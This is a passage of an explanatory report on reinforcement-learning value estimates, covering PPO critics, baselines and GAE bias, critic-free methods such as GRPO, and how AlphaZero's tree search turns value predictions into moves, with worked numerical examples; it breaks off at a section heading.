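# Value estimates used to choose actions and value estimates used only in training

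## What is a value estimate, and what can it be used for?

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes actions followed by more reward more likely. The reward often comes late. A chess program gets its only reward when the game ends, perhaps dozens of moves after the one that decided it, and a language model that writes out a solution may get a reward only for the finished answer. Many methods therefore also train a value estimate, which is a running prediction of how much reward is still to come.

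Systems differ in whether they use this prediction after training. Some compute it at every step and use it to help choose their next action, which is decision-time use. Others use it only to compute training updates, and the finished system runs without it. Because the same trained network can be used either way, telling the two apart requires looking at what the rest of the system does with the network's output, not just at the output itself.

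### A small maze

Suppose a robot starts in a hall. The left door leads to a workshop and the right door to a cellar. Each of those rooms has two more doors, one to the exit and one to a closet. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step. The run ends when the robot enters a closet or reaches the exit.

The state is the robot's situation, which here is the room it is in, and the action is the door it takes. The policy is the part of the system that assigns a probability to each possible action. Suppose the robot is half trained and, in the hall, takes each of the two doors with probability 0.5. It takes the exit door with probability 0.8 in the workshop, but only 0.2 in the cellar, where it has had little practice.

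The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the run. Many methods discount it, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The maze is short enough to leave γ at 1.

The remaining quantities are averages of the return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines V(s) as the expected return when the system starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return when it first takes action a and follows the policy from then on. The difference between them is the advantage:

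A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average in that state. For the half-trained robot the workshop has a value of 0.8 and the cellar 0.2, which makes the hall worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The full set of figures is:

| Room | V | Door | Probability | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.5 | Left, to workshop | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
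| Hall | 0.5 | Right, to cellar | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Workshop | 0.8 | Exit | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Workshop | 0.8 | Closet | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Cellar | 0.2 | Exit | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Cellar | 0.2 | Closet | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |

These values depend on the robot's policy as well as on the maze. The cellar is worth 0.2 even though one of its doors leads straight out. If the robot learned through further training to take that door every time, the cellar's value would rise to 1 in the same maze. Under the best possible policy, all three rooms are worth 1 and the two hall doors are equally good, but under the current policy the left door is clearly better. Anyone who claims that a value estimate is accurate therefore needs to say which policy it is for.

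One more quantity, the temporal-difference (TD) error, compares two successive predictions. When the robot moves from state s to state s′ and collects reward r, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Going left from the hall gives a TD error of 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. No reward has arrived yet, but the predicted return has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. Taking the exit door then gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2, since nothing follows the exit and its value is 0. The two errors add up to 0.5, the difference between the return of 1 and the first prediction of 0.5. The first error also equals the advantage of the left door. With accurate values, the TD error equals the advantage on average for any action, so training methods can use TD errors to estimate advantages.

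The same definitions apply to text. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or piece of a word, as the action. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, sets γ to 1 and places the reward at the end, so V is the expected final reward given the query and the tokens written so far. If the prompt asks for 17 + 25 + 8 and only the answer 50 earns a reward, the value should be high after the line "17 + 25 = 42". It should drop after "17 + 25 = 32", though by less if the model often corrects its own mistakes.

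### Reward and value

Reward comes from the environment or from a reward model, which is a rule or separate network that scores the system's output. Value is the system's prediction of future rewards. In the maze, walking into the workshop gives no reward but raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8.

The difference between rewards and value estimates matters most when one of them is wrong. Suppose the robot's estimate for the cellar is 0.9 instead of 0.2. The estimate is wrong, because the rewards haven't changed and the robot will still get out of the cellar only one time in five. Now suppose the builder has miswired the maze so that the closet gives a reward of 1. An accurate value estimate would then be high for a room from which the robot usually ends up in the closet. Making the prediction more accurate would fix the first error but not the second, because the second is in the rewards being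 predicted.

Anyone can work out the true values in the maze with pencil and paper, but not those of a middlegame chess position or a half-written essay. For these, a system relies on the output of a network trained on past returns. "Value estimate" here always means that learned output.

For language models, a value estimate can also predict something other than the score people have in mind. Liu and colleagues describe the usual reward in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method that limits how far each update moves the policy. A reward function scores the completed text, and each token carries a penalty that grows as the policy makes that token more probable than the original model did. The value model trained on these rewards predicts the final score minus the penalties still to come.

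Some models called reward models estimate values. Process reward models score the steps of an unfinished solution, and some of them learn to estimate the chance that the solution will end in a correct answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, that chance is a value.

### Four places for a value estimate

The first use of a value estimate is as a baseline in training. Suppose the robot goes left and then reaches the exit. A plain policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly in the direction that raises expected return, would reinforce both actions with the same weight, the return of 1. With a baseline, training first subtracts the value of the room where the robot acted. The left door then gets a weight of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The exit door gets only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, because success from the workshop was already likely. Murphy explains that without this subtraction,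 the updates can vary so much from run to run that learning is slow. PPO uses its value estimate this way when it computes advantages, and according to Liu and colleagues, most people who train with PPO deploy only the policy.

A value estimate can also be a target, a number towards which training moves other estimates. TD learning updates the estimate for the state just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

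Here η is a small step size. If the estimate for the hall is still 0, the estimate for the workshop is 0.8 and η is 0.1, one step through the left door raises the hall's estimate to 0.08. The update uses the workshop's estimate in place of the outcome, so it doesn't have to wait for the run to end. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions such as the torques on a robot's joints, trains its Q estimate in the same way, towards the reward plus the Q estimate at the next step. It also uses Q to adjust the policy towards actions with high Q estimates. Q is still being used for training here, because the policy outputs an action directly and can run without Q once training stops.

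In Q-learning, the system uses its value estimates directly to choose actions. It computes Q(s,a) for each available action and takes the action with the highest value, a = argmax Q(s,a), so there is no separate policy network. The deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen images, chose its joystick moves this way. Q-learning also uses the estimates in training, where the highest Q at the next state serves as a target.

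A method that chooses actions directly from value estimates normally needs Q, because V rates states, not actions. When introducing Q, Murphy notes that it is unclear how to derive a policy from V alone. To choose with V, a method must also know where each action leads. For example, a robot with a map could look up the value of the room behind each door and pick the better one. With text, appending a token to the text so far gives the next state exactly, so a method can rank candidate tokens with V.

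The last use of a value estimate is to evaluate positions inside a search. The system looks several steps ahead, and the value estimate scores the positions it reaches, most of which are well before the end. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, does this at every move. The value estimates affect the choice of move through the statistics that the search accumulates, so no single estimate determines the move.

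### The alteration test

This report uses one test throughout to distinguish value estimates used to choose actions from those used only in training. The test is whether changing the trained system's value output while it runs, with everything else kept the same, changes its next action.

If the cellar's value estimate in the maze is changed from 0.2 to 0.9, a robot that always enters the room with the higher value will turn right instead of left. A robot that samples from its trained policy will still choose each door with equal probability, because it doesn't use the value estimate to choose.

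The test works only if the system's weights stay fixed, because altering a baseline during training changes the updates and therefore later actions. A system that keeps learning while it works would need its learning switched off first. The alteration also has to change how the actions compare. Adding 0.1 to both rooms' estimates leaves the workshop ahead, so a robot that chooses entirely by value would still turn left.

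It helps to measure each action's probability as well as which action is taken. Murphy compares two rules for choosing between two actions by their estimated rewards. One rule takes the action with the higher estimate, except for a small share of random choices. When the estimates shift from 4.90 and 5.10 to 5.05 and 4.95, the second action's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05. Under the other rule, an action's probability rises smoothly with its estimate, and the same shift lowers the second action's probability only from 0.55 to 0.48. Both rules choose by the estimates, but with the smooth rule the effect could easily go unnoticed in a handful of trials.

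The value estimate often comes from a value head, an output attached to the same network as the policy. Any alteration to the estimate must then apply to the head's output, because changing the shared layers would also change the policy. The algorithms in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large experimental comparison of training choices, avoid this problem by keeping the policy and the value estimate in two separate networks.

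Liu and colleagues give an example that comes close to the test. The task was to continue the prompt "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive tone. The PPO policy alone gave "bad" as the most likely next token. Adding a tree search that used the value model from training changed the most likely token to "person". This comparison adds a search as well as a value estimate, so a cleaner version would keep the search and change only the values it uses. Such a clean comparison isn't possible in brains, but Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) attempted something similar in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*. They silenced a brain area in rats and, in a model of the rats' behaviour, disrupted one use of value at a time.

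### Two claims

People might care about the result of this test for two reasons, and each rests on a claim that needs evidence.

One claim is that using a value estimate to choose actions makes it more exploitable, meaning that its errors are easier to turn into bad actions. Picking the highest of many estimates favours those that are too high. A robot that chooses by value and wrongly gives the cellar the highest value, 0.9, will go there every time, and anyone who knows of the error can plan around it. If the estimate was used only in training, changing it afterwards doesn't affect the robot's actions. But its errors may already have shaped the policy through the updates, and a policy has weaknesses of its own. Testing the claim therefore means comparing whole systems that use a value estimate to choose actions with whole systems that don't.

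The other claim is that a value estimate is more like motivation in animals when it is used to choose actions. An animal that expects food behind a door goes to the door partly because of that expectation. A value estimate used only to compute training updates seems to lack this connection to present behaviour, because the running system never reads it. But Miller and colleagues note that in formal models of behaviour, predictions of reward both drive choice and support learning. An estimate used only in training may therefore also have a counterpart in animals, and the claim depends on which of the two roles motivation belongs to.

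## Why can a model trained with PPO discard its value estimate?

A language model trained with PPO draws each token from the probabilities that its policy outputs, without using a value estimate. Developers can therefore delete the value network after training without changing the probability of any answer. How much the estimate affected the policy during training depends on how the advantages were computed. In one common setting, the estimate changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. In others, its errors bias the policy towards particular actions, and deleting the network doesn't remove that bias.

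### One PPO update

Take the earlier prompt, 17 + 25 + 8, with a reward of 1 for the answer 50 and 0 for any other. Besides the policy, training needs a network that estimates values, which researchers often call the critic. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, describe how developers usually make one. They copy the starting language model, or a reward model if they have one, and swap the layer that outputs token probabilities for a layer that outputs a single number. Each round of training then runs as follows:

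1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the training program stores the probability of every token it chose.
2. A rule-based checker or a reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The critic estimates V at every token, and the program combines these estimates with the rewards to get an advantage for each token.
4. An update to the policy makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable.
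5. An update to the critic moves its estimates towards the returns that followed, by reducing the squared error (V(s) − G)², where G is the return.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents the procedure as an algorithm in which steps 4 and 5 run several times on small portions of the same answers. The next round starts with new answers from the updated policy.

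Suppose the critic gives 0.6 for the bare prompt, 0.9 after the line "17 + 25 = 42" and 0.2 after "17 + 25 = 32". Suppose also that each line is one action, and that its advantage is the return minus the value just before it. In a correct answer, the first line gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the second gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. In a wrong answer that begins with "17 + 25 = 32", the first line gets 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 and the second gets 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The line with the mistake gets the more negative advantage, although the reward came only at the end.

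Only the policy runs at deployment. The value estimate has no decision-time use here by the alteration test, because setting the critic's output to 1,000 for every text would not change any token probabilities. According to Liu and colleagues, developers often don't save or release the value network, though some decoding methods, covered later, do use it.

### Why a baseline cancels out on average

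Training estimates the policy gradient, the direction that raises expected return, from samples. An action a in state s, followed by return G, contributes

(G − b(s)) ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes the action more probable. The baseline b(s) can be any number that depends on the state but not on the action. Its share of the average contribution is b(s) times the average of ∇ log π(a|s) over the actions the policy might take, and that average is

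Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first step uses the fact that ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the weights are. So the baseline is multiplied by zero in every state and doesn't affect the average, however large its errors are. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version, in which the baseline may depend on everything that happened before the action.

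The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the action. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents that work in a computer terminal, describes a program that updates the critic first in each round but computes advantages from the values the critic gave before that update. If it used the updated values, the baseline for an action would reflect how that action turned out, and the cancellation would fail.

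The baseline b affects how noisy the gradient estimate is. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and its only parameter is the logit θ. The probability of the rewarded action is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. At that point, ∇ log π is 0.5 for the rewarded action and −0.5 for the other, so a sample contributes either 0.5(1 − b) or 0.5b. These contributions have mean 0.25 for any b and variance (1 − 2b)²/16.

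| Baseline b | Contribution of rewarded action | Contribution of other action | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | about 22.6 |

The baseline of 0.5 is the true value of the state, and it removes the noise completely. In general, using the true value as the baseline only brings the variance close to its minimum, as Schulman and colleagues note. With a baseline of 10, a sample of the rewarded action makes that action *less* probable. The mean update is still correct, but it is a small difference between two large errors, and estimating it equally well would take 361 times as many samples as with b = 0.

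A bad baseline can ruin a training run with a limited number of samples. But it doesn't favour any particular action on average, so the finished policy doesn't reproduce any specific mistake in the critic.

### Where the value estimate starts to steer

PPO normally computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues tested on simulated robots learning to walk. GAE adds up TD errors and counts later ones for less:

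Â(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

The hat marks an estimate, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Each TD error adds the discounted value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current one, so V(s(t+1)) appears in the sum twice, with a plus sign in δ(t) and a minus sign in δ(t+1). At λ = 1 these two terms cancel, as do the terms for every later value. This leaves the return minus V(s(t)), which serves only as a baseline. When λ is below 1, the negative term has less weight than the positive one, and V(s(t+1)) keeps a net weight of γ(1 − λ). The proof above doesn't cover this remaining term, because the next state depends on the action just taken.

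Suppose again that the robot in the maze estimates the cellar's value at 0.9 when it is really 0.2, and that its other estimates are right. Going right from the hall gives a TD error of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The next step, out of the cellar, gives an average TD error of −0.7, so the average advantage of the right door is 0.4 − 0.7λ. At λ = 1 this is −0.3, which is correct. At λ = 0 it is 0.4, more than the left door's 0.3, so training will make the robot more likely to go to the cellar. Inside the cellar, the estimate of 0.9 is the baseline for both doors, so its error only adds noise to training on the choice between them.

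In a maze this short, training favors the wrong door only if λ is below about 0.14. Long answers are much more sensitive to λ. *VAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance, illustrates this with the common setting λ = 0.95. A reward 100 tokens ahead enters the sum with weight 0.95^100, or about 0.006, so an early token's credit comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's estimates rather than from the actual outcome.

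Schulman and colleagues accept some of this bias in exchange for lower variance, because returns vary a lot in their robot tasks, where rewards accumulate over many steps. They are still wary of bias, since it remains even with unlimited samples and can lead training to a poor solution. At λ = 1 their estimator has no bias from the critic, however inaccurate the critic is, and below 1 it is biased only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate.

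### Normalization, clipping and shared layers

Many PPO programs also normalize advantages, subtracting the batch's average advantage and dividing by the standard deviation. This corrects for some bad baselines. In the two-action case with b = 10, the advantages are −9 and −10, and in a batch with equal numbers of each, normalization turns them into +1 and −1. Normalization removes an error that is the same in every state, but not one that affects only some prompts.

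PPO limits the size of each update by clipping. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

where clip holds ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 and a positive advantage stops getting a push once it reaches 0.6. With a negative advantage, it stops at 0.4. On the first step after sampling, ρ is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary one, so the proof applies. On later steps, the sign of the advantage decides which limit is in force, and the baseline affects the sign. Even a pure baseline can then change where the policy ends up.

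The critic may also share layers with the policy. *SPO++* (2026) lists recent methods that use a separate value network and others that use one network for both jobs. In a shared network, training on the squared error in step 5 also changes layers that the policy uses. Deleting the value head at the end removes only the final layer, so the shared layers keep the changes made by learning to predict value.

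### How accurate are PPO's value networks?

Researchers can check a critic's predictions on text because they can restart the policy from any unfinished answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this for DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics problems. At each step of a solution, they sampled 256 continuations and treated the share that ended correctly as the true value. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that share. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% over training. Its errors grew towards the end of solutions, where the text was less like the training data. The critic sometimes gave high values to states from which the policy almost never succeeded.

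They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than picking at random.

The 65% figure is hard to interpret by itself. The "true" value is estimated from 256 samples and has a standard error of up to 0.03, so even a perfect critic would sometimes miss it. The ranking test is stronger evidence against the critic, because advantages are used to compare alternatives.

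Yet by the usual measure, these were good critics. That measure is explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V(s)) / Var(R)

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, explains that an explained variance of 1 means the critic predicts every outcome, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the average. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured 0.7 to 0.9. The two findings are compatible if the critic mostly tells easy problems from hard ones. Explained variance is calculated across states from many problems, so such a critic gets a high score even if it can't rank two possible next steps in the same solution.

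Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found this pattern in a more recent model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They too estimated true values from repeated continuations. Those values often jumped from one reasoning step to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved the wrong way. Over training, the critic got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer.

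Their explanation starts from the training target. With one reward at the end and λ = 1, every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. For an answer of T tokens with predictions v(t) and average prediction v̄, the critic's loss splits exactly into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (v(t) − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v(t) − v̄)²

The last term penalizes any variation within the answer. Over enough answers, the loss is still lowest when each prediction equals the true value, so the penalty explains slow or incomplete learning but doesn't change the goal. Neighbouring tokens make the problem worse because their states are almost the same text and produce almost the same update. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per answer, its squared error fell by 36% at 30% of the way through answers, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The trained policies also improved.

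*VinePPO* tests more directly whether the critic's accuracy matters to the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept PPO's settings but replaced the critic with the average result of nine fresh continuations from each step. Each training round took up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the new method matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and about 1.5 times less total time, then exceeded it. Only the value estimates differed, so the critic's errors had slowed the policy's training and lowered its accuracy, even though the policy runs without a critic once trained.

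### Training without a critic

If a critic gives every token in an answer nearly the same value, a simple average might be able to replace the critic. Leave-one-out methods (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) sample several answers to the same prompt and use the average reward as the baseline.

Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the other three, so the correct one gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1 and the others get 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. Because this baseline leaves out the answer's own reward, the cancellation proof applies to it exactly. GRPO subtracts the average of all four, 0.25, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.43, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to a rare success or failure, and a variant called Dr. GRPO skips this step. If all the answers to a prompt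 get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

All the tokens in an answer share one advantage. If the model writes "17 + 25 = 42" and then "42 + 8 = 51", training penalizes the correct first line as much as the wrong second one. An accurate critic would do better here because its value estimate would be high after the first line and drop after the second.

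Developers gave up this finer credit partly to save memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the value network, or critic, for a 7-billion-parameter model at 112 GB during training, which doubles the memory required. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), which tries to bring critics back in a smaller form, describes the shift away from them as largely pragmatic, because they took a lot of computing resources and often failed on long answers with a single reward. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) say in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO.

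### Bringing the critic back

Some of PPO's failures came from how developers set up the critic. Yuan and colleagues, also at ByteDance, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with ordinary PPO, and the model's answers shortened until it stopped reasoning at length. They traced this to a critic copied from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to score unfinished ones lower, so the copied critic's estimates rose as an answer went on, which inflated the advantages of early tokens.

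The cancellation proof shows that a bonus based only on a token's position would cancel on average. But at λ = 0.95, a token also gets credit for leading to a state with a higher estimate. With this critic, a token could get that credit by making the answer look closer to finished. This would explain why the answers got shorter, though Yuan and colleagues don't put it this way.

They trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy before training the policy, and they used separate λ settings, 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 or 0.99 for the policy's advantages. With both changes, the score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 5.6% with ordinary PPO to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. When they set the policy's λ to 1 as well, the score was only 29.4%, so in their tests some bias was worth accepting for less noise. They also argue that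 an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient, but their derivation supports this only for the subtracted V(s(t)). The values of later states remain in the formula, and Schulman and colleagues showed that errors in those values cause bias.

*VAPO* builds on this work and makes the policy's λ depend on the length of the answer l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 0.05, the TD errors that count most for a token come from roughly the next twentieth of the answer. In a 10,000-token answer, that is about 500 tokens, compared with 20 at λ = 0.95. *VAPO* scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, while ordinary PPO scored 5 and DAPO, a critic-free method, scored 50. *VAPO*'s score fell to 11 without critic pretraining, to 33 with a single λ for critic and policy, and to 45 with a fixed policy λ. The critic's set-up clearly mattered, but the 10-point lead over DAPO isn't all due to having a critic. *VAPO*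 also includes four changes unrelated to value estimates, and removing one of them, a looser upper clipping limit, lowered the score to 46.

Work from 2026 has focused on keeping the critic stable and making it more informative. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) replaces a critic that outputs only a number with one that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate. *TPPO* (2026) finds cases where ordinary critics get the direction of a change in value wrong, and trains a critic to predict how value changes along an answer. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps. When explained variance is negative, subtracting the critic's estimate adds noise. *T1* makes the same point, and trains the critic for a full pass through the data before the policy's first update.

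Researchers disagree on the best λ for the policy. *T1* uses 1. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) also starts from 1 and found that 0.99 made training unstable again, but Yuan and colleagues got their best results with 0.99. These two results are hard to compare. To test stability, the 2026 paper trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, while Yuan and colleagues trained a much larger model on harder problems.

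### What is standard now

Critic-free training is still the common choice for reasoning models. *S3AC* (2026) proposes a new critic but calls GRPO and similar methods widely used, citing 2026 reports from DeepSeek, Kimi and Xiaomi. The case for a critic is stronger for agents that carry out long tasks with tools, because each attempt takes so much compute that sampling a whole group per prompt may be impractical. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples one attempt per prompt and relies on a heavily pretrained critic to control the noise. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also samples one attempt per prompt but uses no critic.

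Wei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control tasks, mathematics and terminal agents. They treat the choice as a trade between bias and noise. Let c measure how closely a method's average update points along the true policy gradient, with 1 for a perfect match, and let ν measure its noise. With B sampled answers per update, the expected match is about

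c / √(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches shrink the noise term but can't raise the result above c. A critic tends to lower ν, which helps when batches are small. When λ is below 1, the critic's errors also tend to lower c, and this hurts when batches are large.

The results mostly follow this pattern. In mathematics, the best PPO variant beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, and GRPO matched or beat every PPO variant at 1,024 and above. For terminal agents, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. One PPO run with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. The language models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the agent results come from a single training run per setting.

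The critics in this comparison also received information that an ordinary critic wouldn't. In mathematics they received the reference answer and a worked solution, and for terminal agents they received the grading tests, none of which the policy received. Such a critic is still a valid baseline, because the reference answer is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on which token the policy picks next. But it can't be used as trained after deployment, because a user's question comes without a reference answer.

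## How does AlphaZero turn predicted value into a move?

For any chess position, AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and a single value estimate for the position. The program then runs a search that tries out continuations hundreds or thousands of times, and plays the move that the search tried most often. It doesn't choose directly by move probability or by the value of the resulting position. The value estimate influences the move by changing which continuations the search tries.

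*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, whose value head estimates the expected result for the player about to move, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations step by step and spends more effort on those that look good.

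### One simulation

AlphaZero inherited its search from AlphaGo Zero, a program that played only Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, spell out the steps. The tree begins with only the current position, its root. Every move a from a position s in the tree has a record of four numbers:

- P(s,a), the prior, is the policy's probability for the move.
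- N(s,a), the visit count, is how many simulations have gone through the move.
- W(s,a) is the sum of the value estimates those simulations brought back.
- Q(s,a) is their average, W(s,a)/N(s,a).

This Q plays the same role as the Q estimate in Q-learning, but the program calculates it from many separate outputs of the value head; no network outputs it directly.

A simulation starts at the root with selection. At each position it takes the move with the highest score under the PUCT rule (short for "predictor" and "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"):

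score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum runs over all moves b from the position. Q is higher for moves that have led to good positions so far. The other term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves to which the policy gives a high prior probability and shrinks as a move collects visits. Its numerator grows slowly with the total number of visits, so the search eventually returns to a neglected move. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus relative to Q. The choice of move depends mostly on the prior early in a search and mostly on the average value Q later.

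The program keeps selecting moves down the tree until one leads to a position that isn't in the tree yet. It then adds that position. Each move from the new position gets its prior from the policy and starts with N, W and Q at 0.

The value head evaluates the new position in the same pass through the network. If the game is over, the rules determine the result instead. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played fast games from the new position to the end and recorded who won. AlphaGo Zero dropped these games and relies on the value head alone.

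In the last stage, backup, the program goes back along the path to the root, adds 1 to each visit count, adds the new estimate to each W and recalculates each Q. The players alternate, and a position worth 0.5 to one is worth −0.5 to the other, so the estimate changes sign at every level.

After many simulations, Q is an average weighted toward the opponent's best replies, because the search chooses the opponent's moves by the same rule and so visits those replies most often. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) note in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this kind of search converges to the value under best play by both sides. That guarantee holds only as the number of simulations approaches infinity, and a real search stops far short of that.

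### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations end, the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly move selection favors the most-visited move. At τ = 1, each move's probability is proportional to its visit count, and as τ approaches 0, the most-visited move gets all of the probability. AlphaZero plays the most-visited move in matches. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves so that the games varied.

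AlphaZero chooses a move by visit count rather than by Q because a move with one or two visits can have a high Q from a single lucky estimate. A move collects hundreds of visits only if its average stays high as more estimates come in.

Resigning is the one action that AlphaGo Zero takes directly on predicted value. It resigns when the values of the root and of the best move from it both fall below a threshold. Silver and colleagues played a tenth of the training games to the end regardless, and used these games to set the threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

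### Ten simulations by hand

Suppose a player has two moves, A with prior 0.6 and B with prior 0.4. Every evaluation below A returns 0.2 and every evaluation below B returns 0.5, both from this player's point of view. Let c be 1, close to the 1.25 that Schrittwieser and colleagues used. On the first simulation there are no visits yet, so both scores are 0. The formula doesn't say how to break ties, so in this example we choose A, the move with the higher prior.

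| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move searched | Visits to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.57 | B | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.85 | B | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | B | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | B | 2, 4 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.70 | B | 2, 5 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.68 | A | 3, 5 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.69 | B | 3, 6 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 | B | 3, 7 |

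In the second simulation, A scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.5, and B scores 0 + 0.4 × 1/1 = 0.4. The first two simulations both go to A because the policy prefers it. B's bonus then raises its score above A's. B's first evaluation is 0.5, and after that B gets most of the visits. The program plays B, although its policy alone would have played A.

Now add an error of 0.6 to the value of A, so that evaluations below it return 0.8. B doesn't get a visit until the eighth simulation, and the program plays A. The result is different if only the first evaluation below A is wrong and the later ones return 0.2:

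| Value estimates below A | Visits after 10 simulations | Visits after 800 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 every time | A 3, B 7 | A 53, B 747 |
| 0.8 every time | A 8, B 2 | A 765, B 35 |
| 0.8 the first time, then 0.2 | A 5, B 5 | A 55, B 745 |

A single bad estimate leaves the moves tied after ten simulations but has almost no effect after 800, because by then it is one of 55 numbers in an average. If the error affects every position below A, a longer search makes things worse, raising A's share of the visits from 80% to 96%.

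This is decision-time use under the alteration test, because changing only the value output changes the move the program plays. A smaller change, such as raising A's value from 0.2 to 0.3, would change the visit counts, but B would still be ahead in a long search.

Silver and colleagues used the averaging to explain how AlphaZero could compete with conventional chess programs while examining far fewer positions. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish, the conventional program it played, examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. Conventional programs take the best value for each side at every level of the tree, so one position with a badly inflated estimate can determine the value of a whole branch. Silver and colleagues argue that such errors tend to cancel out in AlphaZero's average.

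Their argument is plausible, but they didn't test it by using the same network in both kinds of search. It also depends on the errors differing from position to position. In Go, opponents have found families of positions that strong programs consistently misjudge in the same direction.

### The training loop

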